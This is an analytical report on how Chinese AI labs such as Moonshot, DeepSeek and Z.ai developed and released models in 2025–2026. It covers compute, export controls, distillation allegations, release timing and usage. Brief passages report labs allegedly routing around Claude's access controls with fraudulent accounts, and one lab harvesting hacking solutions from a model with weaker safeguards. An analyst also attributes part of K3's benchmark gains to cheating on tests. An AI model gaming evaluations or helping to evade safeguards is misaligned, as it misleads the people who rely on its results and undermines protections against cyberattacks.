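Outside estimates of the compute used for later training are higher. Epoch AI's estimate for R1 is 0.6 × 10²⁴ operations above its estimate for V3, a difference of about 18%. For K2 Thinking, Epoch AI estimates a total of 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations. If K2's pretraining took 3.0 × 10²⁴, the remaining training used 40% as much compute as pretraining. Both percentages are approximate, but they fit a trend in which updates still take less compute than new base models but no longer a negligible amount.

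The next table compares Chinese and US models from 2025. Compute is in units of 10²⁴ operations, and the fourth column gives Epoch AI's confidence in its estimates.

| Model | Company | Training compute | Confidence | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 4.0 | Confident | 139.3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI | 4.2 | Likely | 145.1 |
| Qwen3-235B, July version | Alibaba | 4.8 | Likely | 145.3 |
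| Qwen3-Max | Alibaba | 15 | Speculative | 145.3 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 66 | Speculative | 150.0 |
| Grok 3 | xAI | 350 | Likely | 138.7 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 500 | Speculative | 147.4 |

By these estimates, GPT-5 used about 16 times as much compute as K2 Thinking, and Grok 4 used almost 120 times as much. The scores follow compute only loosely. Grok 3 used nearly 90 times as much compute as R1 but scored slightly lower, although R1 is a reasoning model and the tested version of Grok 3 was not. Qwen3-Max, also tested in a version without reasoning, only equalled the much smaller Qwen3-235B, which was tested with reasoning. These comparisons are encouraging for labs with few chips, but GPT-5 still scored well above every Chinese model in the table.

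The rule of thumb puts the next generation's training compute at roughly 6.8 × 10²⁴ operations for GLM-5 and 9.7 × 10²⁴ for V4-Pro, which has 49 billion active parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. V4-Pro's figure is nearly three times V3's, but only about a seventh of the estimate for GPT-5, which came out eight months before V4-Pro.

### K3 and the case for a bigger base

In the K3 report, Moonshot explained why it did more than update its existing models. Open models had improved quickly through post-training, but most of their bases had stayed near one trillion parameters. Moonshot argued that if every lab applied similar methods to bases of similar size, open models would end up alike and fall further behind the best closed ones. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* contrasts this with DeepSeek's priority for V4, which was to process long texts more efficiently.

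K3 has 2.78 trillion parameters and activates 104.2 billion for each token, so it uses about 3.2 times as much computation per token as K2. Before the K3 report appeared, *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, put the active parameters at 50 billion. An estimate of training computation based on that number would have been about half the correct figure. Pretraining K3 on 15.5 trillion tokens, the number used for K2's base model, would take 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, and more tokens would raise the figure in proportion.

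Moonshot offset part of the expense with a more efficient design. *Kimi K3* (2026), the technical report, gives an improvement in "scaling efficiency" of about 2.5 times over K2. Moonshot fitted a curve for each design relating training compute to the error in predicting unseen text. According to these curves, K3's design needs about 40 percent as much compute as K2's to reach the same error. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) reports this as an increase of 250 percent, but a factor of 2.5 is an increase of 150 percent. If the factor holds at K3's size, using 3.2 times K2's compute would have the same effect as using eight times K2's compute on the old design. The factor is Moonshot's own measurement, and a lower prediction error doesn't translate directly into better work for a customer.

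Three changes to the architecture contribute to the gain, along with better data and training methods. In standard attention, the model compares each new token with all earlier ones, so the work per token keeps growing. In K3, three out of four attention layers instead keep a fixed-size memory and update it with each token. The second change lets each layer draw selectively on the output of earlier blocks of layers. In Moonshot's experiments, a model built this way matched a standard one while using 20% less training compute. The third change is that K3 sends each token to only 16 of the 896 experts in a layer.

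Moonshot had tried the new attention mechanism in October 2025 in Kimi Linear, a model with 48 billion parameters, so part of K3's development was under way before K2 Thinking and K2.5 came out. The fixed-size memory also reduced the compute needed for post-training, which let Moonshot run reinforcement learning experiments with million-token texts on a few hundred GPUs.

### Export controls and Chinese chips

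The US government restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024. Nvidia responded with weaker versions for the Chinese market. DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on one of them, the H800 (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026, *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*). The H800's successor, the H20, needed an export licence from April 2025, and Nvidia wrote off billions of dollars of inventory. The US allowed H20 sales again that summer, and in January 2026 it began to consider licences for the more powerful H200 case by case. Jin and colleagues, writing after K3's launch in July 2026, still describe restrictions on advanced hardware as persistent.

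The kind of chip matters as well as the number. The H20 does far fewer calculations per second than Nvidia's unrestricted H100, but its memory is slightly faster. Pretraining depends mostly on calculation speed, while reinforcement learning consists largely of generating text, which depends heavily on memory speed. The rules may therefore have hurt pretraining more than post-training. Moonshot has H20s, because it adapted two of K3's benchmarks to run on them, but it may have trained the model on other chips.

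The H800's main handicap was a slower connection to other chips, and DeepSeek's engineering deals with exactly this problem. A mixture-of-experts model constantly sends tokens between chips that hold different experts. V4's software divides the experts into small groups, so that one group computes while data for the next is in transit. The transfer costs no extra time as long as the ratio of a chip's computing speed to its connection speed stays below the ratio of work to data. Each time V4-Pro sends a token to an expert, it needs 6*hd* operations and moves 3*h* bytes, where *h* is the width of the token's representation and *d* the inner width of the expert:

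6*hd* / 3*h* = 2*d* = 6,144 operations per byte

A chip performing 1,000 trillion operations a second would need a connection of only about 163 gigabytes a second. DeepSeek tested the method on Nvidia and Huawei Ascend chips and found it 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as strong alternatives in general use.

Z.ai likewise adapted GLM-5 to chips from Huawei, Cambricon and Baidu's Kunlunxin. But running a finished model on Chinese chips is easier than training a new one on them. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train its next model on Huawei's Ascend chips, met persistent technical problems and returned to Nvidia chips. Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its Atlas 900 system links 384, and the company planned to deliver the Atlas 950, with 8,192, at the end of 2026. Large linked systems suit models like K3, which Moonshot recommends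 running on at least 64 connected chips.

The shortage is easiest to see in the labs' services. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers after K3's launch because it lacked computing capacity. Z.ai raised the price of its coding subscription by 30% within days of releasing GLM-5. DeepSeek left gaps in its V4 comparison table because the APIs for K2.6 and GLM-5.1 were overloaded. It had similar trouble with the API for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, so overloaded services aren't unique to companies under export controls.

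### Do scarce chips slow releases or encourage them?

Lab leaders mostly say the chip shortage slows them down. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the chip ban, never money. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then head of Alibaba's Qwen team, said that OpenAI devoted a massive amount of computing to next-generation research, while serving existing customers took up most of Alibaba's. This suggests that scarcity delays new base models because serving customers uses chips needed for training, and a successful release brings more customers.

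The long wait for V4 fits that explanation but doesn't prove it. Rivals expected the model before the Lunar New Year in February 2026, but the preview came more than two months later. Failed training on Ascend chips would explain some of the delay, but so would the design, since DeepSeek changed the attention mechanism, the connections between layers and the training algorithm together. It also had to suppress sudden jumps in the training error, partly with a safeguard that slowed training by about 20% while it was active. A lab with plenty of chips would have faced the same technical risks, though it could have run more experiments in parallel.

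Scarcity may instead make labs inventive and push them towards small, frequent updates. Jin and colleagues found that Chinese research shifted towards compression and more efficient fine-tuning and use of models after the 2022 controls. With a context of one million tokens, V4-Pro needs only 27% of the computation per token and 10% of the memory for earlier text that V3.2 needs. Moonshot presents K3's efficiency as an achievement "despite constrained hardware resources", in Xinhua's words. But companies without a chip shortage also want efficient models. Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, sees the same trend in Nemotron 3, a model from the chipmaker Nvidia.

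Chip scarcity is an even weaker explanation for the frequency of updates. OpenAI and Anthropic have far more computing power than the Chinese labs, yet they released flagship models at least as often in 2025. Any company with a good base model can improve it quickly through post-training, so scarcity isn't needed to explain a new version every three months.

On balance, the evidence that scarce chips delay new base models is stronger than the evidence that they push labs towards frequent updates. The delay has limits, though, because Moonshot nearly tripled the size of its flagship in a year under export controls, and then found enough capacity for the much larger post-training run behind K3.1 Pro. Moonshot had enough computing capacity to train a model of K3's size before it had enough to serve everyone who wanted to use it.

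## What labs take from each other's work

Chinese labs can save scarce computing power by learning from what other labs have already tried. If ten methods look equally promising and only one works, a frontier lab testing them one at a time needs 5.5 trials on average, while a lab that already knows the answer needs one. DeepSeek's R1 shows that a follower can catch up without being given the full recipe. OpenAI did not publish how it trained o1, but it did reveal that reinforcement learning could teach a model to reason at length, and that this improved results on mathematics and programming tests. DeepSeek matched o1 on such tests about four months later.

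Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher quoted in Willison (2025), observed that some Chinese labs started developing large models only after DeepSeek's success, and that many came close to the best open models in just six months. Labs gain less from each other's work as they approach the frontier, because there is less left to copy.

### Ideas from published research

Moonshot based K2 on a design that DeepSeek had published. In its technical report, Moonshot describes K2's architecture as similar to that of DeepSeek-V3, including a form of attention that compresses the model's memory of earlier text. Moonshot increased the number of experts in a layer from 256 to 384 and reduced the number of attention heads, the units that compare tokens in parallel, from 128 to 64. K2 came out in July 2025, a little over six months after V3.

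Z.ai adopted DeepSeek's sparse attention faster. DeepSeek introduced this mechanism in the experimental version of V3.2 on 29 September 2025. For each new token, a small scoring network picks out 2,048 earlier tokens, and the main attention compares the new token only with those. At the end of a 128,000-token text, that is 1.6% of the earlier tokens. Z.ai released GLM-5, whose model card lists the same mechanism, 136 days after DeepSeek's experimental model. Z.ai must have adopted the idea well before GLM-5's release, since it had to train the model to use it.

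Moonshot's K3 combines ideas from several labs. *On Kimi K3*, by thezvi, quotes a list in which the researcher Gavin Leech traces two of K3's components to rivals. The first spreads work evenly among the model's experts. Leech links it to DeepSeek's method for V3, which came out almost 19 months before K3. That method raises an expert's routing score when the expert receives too few tokens and lowers the score when it receives too many. The second component adds a gate to DeepSeek's compressed attention, an idea Leech credits to Alibaba's Qwen team. Leech is judging from outside, though, and labs can arrive at similar ideas independently.

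Labs benefit most from borrowed architectures when they train a new generation of models, so this borrowing can't explain the frequent updates between generations. Training software can spread faster because a lab can use it with a model it already has. According to Kimi, Moonshot released six code repositories alongside K3 under permissive licences, including its attention code and the sandbox platform it used for reinforcement learning.

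### Learning from another lab's model

Distillation can help with every update. When a lab distils its own specialist models, it can adjust the student model's probabilities to match the teachers'. A competitor using a closed model mostly gets text, so it has to use other methods. The simplest is to collect the stronger model's answers, preferably with their reasoning, and train the student to reproduce them.

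The stronger model can also act as a judge, scoring several answers that the student writes to the same problem. The lab can then train the student on the best answers, which is called rejection sampling, or use the scores as rewards in reinforcement learning. Either way, the student learns from the stronger model's judgement without copying its words. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) counts this as distillation, although strict distillation requires access to the model itself.

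DeepSeek measured the benefit of a strong teacher in its R1 paper, using Alibaba's open Qwen2.5-32B as the student. Reinforcement learning alone raised the student to 47.0% on the 2024 AIME. Training the same model on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1, without any reinforcement learning, raised it to 72.6%. A small model can therefore gain a lot from a much stronger one, but the gain for a model like K3 is harder to predict, because K3 is already close to its alleged teachers in ability and US companies hide much of their models' reasoning.

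### What US companies and officials allege

In February 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all alleged that others had tried to copy US models. OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had written code to obtain outputs from US models for distillation, according to *OpenAI Suspects DeepSeek of Improving Models through Distillation*. Google described a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to copy Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English, Computer Weekly reported. Anthropic gave the most detailed account in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

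Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. It alleges that the labs got around this through resellers and networks of accounts under false identities. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) extended the accusation to seven labs.

| Lab | Exchanges alleged in February 2026 | Exchanges alleged in September 2026 | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
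| Alibaba | – | over 151 million | May–July 2026 |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million | May–July 2026 |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 |
| Z.ai | – | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July 2026 |
| Xiaomi | – | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April 2026 |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no figure | – |
| SenseTime | – | no figure | – |

The counts cover periods too different for a simple ranking. DeepSeek's count averages about 860,000 exchanges a day, against 250,000 for Moonshot if its count covers all of May, June and July. Not every exchange was a training example. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some customers' requests to Claude without telling them, passed off the replies as their own models' and saved at least some of the replies for training. Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up text it had already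 collected. Alibaba also had Claude help with research and training software, which is a benefit of using a good coding model rather than distillation.

Anthropic says it identified the labs from network addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other companies. It says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched data from Moonshot's accounts to the public profiles of senior staff. It caught MiniMax's campaign before the resulting model came out. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during that campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. If that is accurate, a US lab's release gives its competitors better training material almost at once. Outsiders can't easily check these findings because Anthropic holds the records, and Anthropic competes with these labs and uses the findings to argue for export controls.

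Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote on 22 July that the government had information that Moonshot "distilled Anthropic's Fable for the development of its K3 model", according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026). OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman said that week that it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had learned from GPT models, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

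There is little public evidence for Kratsios's specific claim. Fable 5 launched only 37 days before K3, which left time for little more than some late post-training. According to Anthropic's September report, Moonshot's traffic went mostly to Opus, an older line of Claude models. The lab it links to Fable is Z.ai, which tried to draw out Fable's hacking skills and gave up because of the safeguards. Moonshot may well have trained K3 on Claude's outputs without using Fable much.

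The accusations continued into the autumn. On 8 September, the National Security Agency and other US agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from American models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). ThreatCluster's *U.S. Accuses Chinese AI Firms of Systematic Distillation of Proprietary Models* puts the alleged extraction at billions of tokens since at least late 2024. On 30 September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation (Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026)). A month later, Kimi K3.1 Pro and the October update of DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash were both reported to have benefited from distilling GPT-6 Astra (Deccan Chronicle's *DeepSeek, Moonshot Used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra To Train Latest Models* (2026)).

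### The replies from China

China's commerce ministry rejected the K3 accusation as baseless, in a statement that CSET translated as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. It argued that Chinese models are released too soon after US ones to depend on them, and that US companies distil Chinese models too, though it named no such company. The timing argument has some force for Fable but much less for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, the older models that Anthropic accuses Alibaba of copying.

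In June, Anthropic first accused Alibaba of distilling its model. Alibaba did not respond to a request for comment, according to Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. Anthropic dated the campaign from 22 April to 5 June, according to Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. Chen and Zhang quote Tian Feng, who called the accusation an attempt to hold back China's progress and said distillation was standard practice in the industry. Tian used to head a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic added to the companies it accused three months later. Distillation is common, but Anthropic objects to labs using its model without permission and through false accounts. Critics outside China point out that US labs face accusations of their own over their training data.

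### How much distillation contributes

Even 100 billion distilled tokens would be less than 1% of the 15.5 trillion on which Moonshot pretrained K2, so distillation can't have replaced pretraining. But post-training needs far less data. Anthropic reports that in its own experiments, distillation produced significant gains in coding, agent work and reasoning with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected.

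Some features of K3 suggest that it learned from Claude's text. One user quoted by thezvi found that it called itself Claude about one time in ten, and others noticed that its reasoning resembled Claude's, for example in ending with decisions about formatting. But text written by Claude is common on the web, so K3 could have picked up some of this in ordinary pretraining. We also can't tell from the resemblance how much Claude's text improved K3.

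Leech attributes 15% of K3's unusually large benchmark gains to distillation from Claude:

| Alleged use of Claude or other frontier models | Share of the gains |
|---|---|
| Copying outputs | 3% |
| Having frontier models grade Moonshot's own synthetic data | 5% |
| Rejection sampling with frontier models as judges | 7% |

These are guesses. Leech assigns larger shares to training aimed at benchmarks (25%) and to cheating on tests (20%). thezvi considers distillation clearly part of the explanation for K3, but nowhere near all of it. Dean Ball, a policy analyst at OpenAI, doesn't think distillation can explain away the model's performance, and his view carries some weight because he works for a competitor. Researchers interviewed for *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) pointed to the lack of evidence and to K3's technical innovations.

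Comparing labs doesn't settle the matter either. Alibaba has by far the highest count, but its models did not score above K3 or GLM-5.3 on the Intelligence Index in September. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly banned researchers from distilling rivals' models in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). If ByteDance did fall behind because of the ban, that would be evidence that distillation matters, but ByteDance also differs from the start-ups in its products and priorities.

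### Hacking skills as a test

US companies block many requests for help with cyberattacks, so a model trained on their public outputs should be weaker at hacking than at ordinary programming. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found this pattern in K3. They tested models on 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The leading US models, with their safeguards switched off, averaged 76.2%, compared with 32.2% for K3 and 24.4% for GLM-5.2. The US models took full control in 20 of the 41 tasks, while K3 did so in none. K3 did better in a simulated attack on a company network, reaching step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the US models.

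K3 might also have done poorly because Moonshot did little to train it in hacking, or because it struggles with long, difficult tasks of any kind. GLM-5.3's jump in hacking skill over GLM-5.2 makes the test harder to interpret. Anthropic attributes the jump to Z.ai building hacking exercises before the release and collecting solutions from another US lab's model, whose safeguards it considered weaker. Researchers therefore need to know what a lab trained on before they can treat a weak result as good evidence that safeguards blocked distillation, or a strong one as good evidence that the lab got past them.

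### Why Moonshot and Z.ai improved faster on one index

According to scaling01, Moonshot and Z.ai have improved faster on the Intelligence Index than the US labs since some time between August and October 2025. The analyst suggests some possible reasons, including that the Chinese labs use distillation, that catching up is easier than leading, that they train for well-known tests, and that the comparison uses the two fastest Chinese labs.

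The scale itself could create such a difference, because scores can't exceed 100 and points become harder to gain near the top. To correct for this, scaling01 converted each score *s* with the formula log(*s* / (100 − *s*)). On the new scale, going from 80 to 90 counts twice as much as going from 50 to 60. The Chinese labs still improved faster, which is unsurprising because the top models scored about 60 in July and the correction changes little in the middle of the scale.

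Distillation doesn't explain especially well when the speed-up began. US agencies say the practice had begun by late 2024, many months before Moonshot and Z.ai started to gain ground, although the labs may have done much more of it later. Selection can't fully explain the speed-up, because Moonshot gained another 11 points with K3.1 Pro after scaling01 had singled out the lab.

The results differ on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is a broader measure. By scaling01's estimates, Anthropic gained 25 points a year on it, Z.ai 16.2, OpenAI 14.3 and Moonshot 13.8, so Moonshot improved more slowly than both US labs. Coding and agent tasks make up 58% of the Intelligence Index that scaling01 analysed, and labs can train models on such tasks with reinforcement learning. That favours the explanation based on visible tests. But Anthropic says the distillation campaigns also concentrated on coding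 and agent work, so distillation would produce much the same pattern.

Other evidence could separate these causes:

- If distillation matters most, a lab's progress should slow when it loses access to US models. Anthropic has tightened its defences this year, but the reported use of GPT-6 Astra suggests that labs can switch to another teacher.
- If catching up is simply easier, progress should slow near the frontier even for a lab with full access. Moonshot's next flagship will be informative, because K3.1 Pro was only three points behind the leader at launch.
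- If labs are training for visible tests, their gains should be much smaller on new, unpublished tasks of the same kind and difficulty.
- To rule out selection, an analyst would have to choose the labs first and measure their progress afterwards.

The cleanest test of distillation's effect would repeat DeepSeek's R1 experiment at a larger scale, training the same base model with and without a US model's outputs. The evidence so far supports a mixture of causes and doesn't show that distillation is the largest.

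### Western products built on Chinese models

Companies outside China build on Chinese work too, mostly by downloading open weights. Cursor, a US company that makes programming software, built its Composer 2 model on a Kimi model. In August, Fortune (2026) reported that Thomson Reuters had developed its Thomson-1 model from a system based on Alibaba's Qwen and uses it to review documents, a job it previously gave to Claude. Fortune also reported that the legal software company Harvey, whose investors include OpenAI, had trained its Harvey Tenet model on top of Kimi K3. Harvey said the new model outperformed both K3 and leading US models, including Fable 5.

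Harvey announced its model within about a month of Moonshot publishing K3's weights. It could work that fast because it started with a finished model, whereas a lab that distils Claude still has to supply its own base model. Harvey also didn't need false accounts, since Moonshot lets others build on the weights, subject to its licence.

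## Why labs hurry: rivals, investors and the calendar

A lab with a finished base model can stop post-training and release the model, or train for another month and release a better one. Waiting is risky, because a competitor may launch first and win over customers who can switch models within minutes.

### The rush before the Lunar New Year

Chinese companies usually wind down in the weeks before the Lunar New Year. In 2026, when the holiday fell on 17 February, the AI labs spent those weeks launching models:

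| Launch in 2026 | Lab | Model |
|---|---|---|
| January | Baidu | Ernie 5.0 |
| Late January | Alibaba | Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a reasoning version of Qwen3-Max |
| 27 January | Moonshot | K2.5 |
| 12 February | Z.ai | GLM-5 |
| 12 February | MiniMax | M2.5 |
| February | ByteDance | Seed2.0 |
| 16 February | Alibaba | Qwen3.5 |

The five labs in the release table launched three flagships in the last week before the holiday, which was probably not a coincidence. In the first half of 2026, they together launched one every 16 days on average. If launches came at random at that rate, the chance of three or more in any one week would be about 1% (1 − e^(−λ)(1 + λ + λ²/2), where λ = 7/16 is the expected number per week).

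*DeepSeek Didn't Show Up* attributes the rush to rumours that DeepSeek would release V4 before the 2026 Lunar New Year. A lab that launched after V4 risked going unnoticed. R1, released nine days before the 2025 holiday, had shown how much attention a launch at that time of year could attract. V4 did not come out in time for the 2026 holiday.

The rumours can't fully explain the rush, because there were also reports that V4 would be late. The Decoder's *Chinese AI companies rush to ship new models before Lunar New Year* cited a source who expected only a small update from DeepSeek because the growing size of its next major model had delayed training. The article also reported that Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba were spending billions of yuan on holiday advertising for their chatbots. Tencent's promotions followed tactics that had once helped WeChat dominate digital payments, according to GMT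 Eight's *One Year After DeepSeek, Chinese AI Firms Accelerate Model Launches* (2026). For companies with popular apps, the holiday was therefore a good time to have a new model whether or not DeepSeek launched one.

That reason applies much less to MiniMax, which earned about 73% of its 2025 revenue outside mainland China. Fear of its rivals better explains the release of M2.5. The Decoder had reported that MiniMax was preparing M2.2, but it released M2.5 instead. *DeepSeek Didn't Show Up* describes M2.5 as an incremental upgrade, probably timed to answer other labs' models.

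The other launches moved by a few weeks at most. GLM-5 has a new base model, and Z.ai could not have cut months from its pretraining in response to a rumour. GLM-5 came out soon after GLM-4.7, but GLM-5.1 followed almost as quickly with no holiday approaching. Alibaba took almost exactly as long over Qwen3.5 as it had over its previous flagship. Labs also release models close together at other times of year. Seven leading developers around the world updated their models between 1 and 11 September, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026).

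### Launches around news and conferences

In June, US officials briefly cut off some users outside the United States from Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. Z.ai took advantage of this days later by announcing GLM-5.2 with the message that "frontier intelligence should not belong to only a few people". In *China's Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs*, Gordon (2026) describes how Z.ai courts governments that want models they can run on their own hardware. GLM-5.2 must have been nearly ready before the cutoff, which can therefore have affected little more than the announcement's date and wording.

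Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July, on the eve of the World AI Conference in Shanghai. President Xi Jinping promised openness and international cooperation in a speech at an AI conference that month, which suited a Chinese lab about to give away its largest model. But Moonshot would probably have launched K3 in mid-July anyway on its usual quarterly schedule, and there is no public evidence that officials influenced the date.

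### Stock listings and the cost of research

Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, listed in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026, and MiniMax listed there the same month. Both now publish accounts, which show how far they depend on investors. The table covers the first half of 2026 and draws on Zhipu's and MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (both 2026). MiniMax's research spending comes from Caixin Global (2026), and Z.ai's adjusted loss comes from Bamboo Works' *Direct Drive does AI* (2026). Z.ai's figures are converted at about 6.7 yuan to the dollar.

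| First half of 2026 | Z.ai | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $142 million | $117 million |
| Growth over a year earlier | 400% | 283% |
| Gross profit | $37 million | $21 million |
| Research and development | $317 million | $297 million |
| Adjusted net loss | $292 million | $293 million |

Z.ai spent about 8.5 times its gross profit (revenue minus the direct costs of providing the service) on research, and MiniMax about 14 times. MiniMax also spent more on research in those six months than the $253 million it spent in all of 2025. Neither company can pay for its next models from sales, so both need investors to believe that sales will keep growing fast.

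Most of that growth has to come from customers who can easily leave. Z.ai's revenue from its API and open platform rose from about 29 million yuan to 825 million in a year, and now makes up 86.5% of its total revenue. Its older business of installing models on clients' own servers typically ties customers in for longer. Analysts expected Z.ai's revenue to reach 5 billion yuan for 2026, according to The Standard (2026). Z.ai took in 954 million in the first half, so it would need more than four times as much in the second to meet that forecast.

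Shareholders have reacted strongly to new models, including those of competitors. Z.ai's shares rose by over 40% in one day in February, shortly after it released GLM-5. In June, after GLM-5.2 came out, the company was briefly worth more than HK$1 trillion (about $128 billion), some 1,200 times its 2025 revenue. Gordon reports that Z.ai's shares then fell by 40% in two days after Moonshot launched K3.

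Some jumps reflected news other than model releases. The February rise also followed a price increase and news of more chip partners. Z.ai's shares climbed by as much as 35% after its first annual results, according to Particle.news' *Zhipu Reports 132% Revenue Growth and Wider Losses in First Post-IPO Results*. MiniMax's shares closed at HK$752.50 on 2 March, more than four and a half times their offer price, at the time of its own first results (CnTechPost's *MiniMax reports 159% revenue surge in 1st post-IPO earnings* (2026)). But release speed had become something to show investors. asiabits' *$79 million in revenue, 236 million users, but $1.87 billion in losses* (2026) begins its details of MiniMax's results with the company's three model versions in 108 days.

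Listing on the stock market has given labs more money and more nervous investors, but release dates alone don't show that it made them release models faster. Z.ai's releases were an average of 74 days apart before its listing and 67 days apart afterwards, a small difference for so few releases. MiniMax sped up until March and then slowed down. Moonshot, which was not listed, kept releasing models quarterly throughout.

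### Moonshot's planned listing

Moonshot was preparing to list before it released K3, and told its investors of the plan within days of the launch. According to *China’s Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026), the company thought the time was right because its annual recurring revenue, a projection from current sales, had grown from $200 million in April to $300 million in June. K3 also helped the case for listing. In February, Moonshot was reportedly seeking a valuation of $10 billion. It was discussing more than $30 billion in July and $50 billion by September.

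Moonshot AI filed confidentially for a Hong Kong listing in early September, after unwinding its overseas holding structure to satisfy Chinese regulators (Osawa, in *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO*). China Money Network (2026), in *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise*, puts the planned raise at $3 billion, while *Moonshot's $5bn Hong Kong IPO and the gap in export controls* (Constantin, 2026) puts it at $5 billion. A week later, *Chinese AI startup Moonshot reportedly eyes Hong Kong, Shanghai dual-listing* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Moonshot was also considering Shanghai, because it needed cash and many other companies were waiting to list in Hong Kong.

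A company about to sell shares has reason to want a recent, highly ranked model. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro seven weeks after the filing, but the wait for that model was the longest in the company's recent record, so Moonshot did not rush it out to please investors.

### Switching models on OpenRouter

OpenRouter is a marketplace where software developers can reach hundreds of models through a single API, and often switch models by changing the name in the request. Open weights make it even easier for customers to leave a lab, because other companies can host the same model and compete on price. The lab that trained the model is its only seller until it publishes the weights, which for K3 happened 11 days after launch. After that, the lab's surest way to win customers back from cheaper hosts is to release a better model.

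Before switching, a business still has to check that the new model does its job reliably. Tunguz (2025), a venture capitalist who writes about OpenRouter's data, also noted that even drastic cost differences did not fully shift demand. But the most popular open models have changed often. DeepSeek's share of open-model use fell from nearly 80% in early 2025 to 40% by the end of the year. MiniMax's M2.5 then took first place on OpenRouter within two weeks of its launch, when its weekly use nearly tripled to 2.45 trillion tokens, according to Gülen (2026), in *Chinese AI models hit 61% market share on OpenRouter*.

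DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash started even faster, processing about a trillion tokens in the 24 hours after its release on 10 September. The table shows weekly use of several models in trillions of tokens, with each model's share of the platform's total in brackets. The October figures come from Chu's *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (2026), and the November figures from Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026).

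| Model | 7–13 September | 5–11 October | 16–22 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent Hy4 Preview | 16.8 (13%) | 8.3 (5%) | no figure |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | sixth place | 41 (24%) | 15.4 (7%) |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash-1017 | not yet released | not yet released | 65 (31%) |
| Z.ai GLM-5.3-Flash | 11.9 (9%) | 12.2 (7%) | 12.2 (6%) |
| Whole platform | 127 | 172 | 210 |

Tencent's Hy4 Preview lost half its use in the four weeks after DeepSeek's launch, while the platform grew by a third. Developers may have moved to V4.1-Flash, but use would also have dropped if a free offer had ended. According to Sinolytics, free access to Tencent's previous model, Hy3, had contributed to a surge in token use earlier in the year. GLM-5.3-Flash kept its users and lost share only because the market grew.

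V4.1-Flash then lost most of its use to DeepSeek's October update, but five weeks later the older version still received about a fifth of the two versions' combined tokens, so many customers don't switch at once even when the replacement comes from the same company. The same thing happened in early August, when use of DeepSeek's finished V4-Flash grew by 570% in a week, while its April preview lost 19% and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 lost 14% (华侨网's *连续15周霸榜！中国AI大模型调用量缘何跑赢美国？* (2026)). Tencent's Hy3 gained 67% that week, so a popular launch doesn't take users from every rival.

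### What the token counts leave out

In the week of 5 to 11 October, Chinese models processed 86.74 trillion tokens on OpenRouter and US models 18.97 trillion, according to Chu. The platform's total was 172 trillion, so these figures leave out 66.29 trillion tokens, or 39%. Models from other countries probably don't account for most of the gap, because the country totals appear to cover only the nine most-used models. Codesota's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026) explains that OpenRouter's public chart shows only those nine and puts the rest under "Others".

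The figures for individual models support this. The top five models, all Chinese, total 81.82 trillion tokens. That leaves 4.92 trillion of the Chinese total, which would fit a single model in ninth place, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 in eighth with 5.02 trillion. The rest of the US total would fit two models in sixth and seventh place. Yicai Global likewise describes the November figures as totals for six Chinese and three US models.

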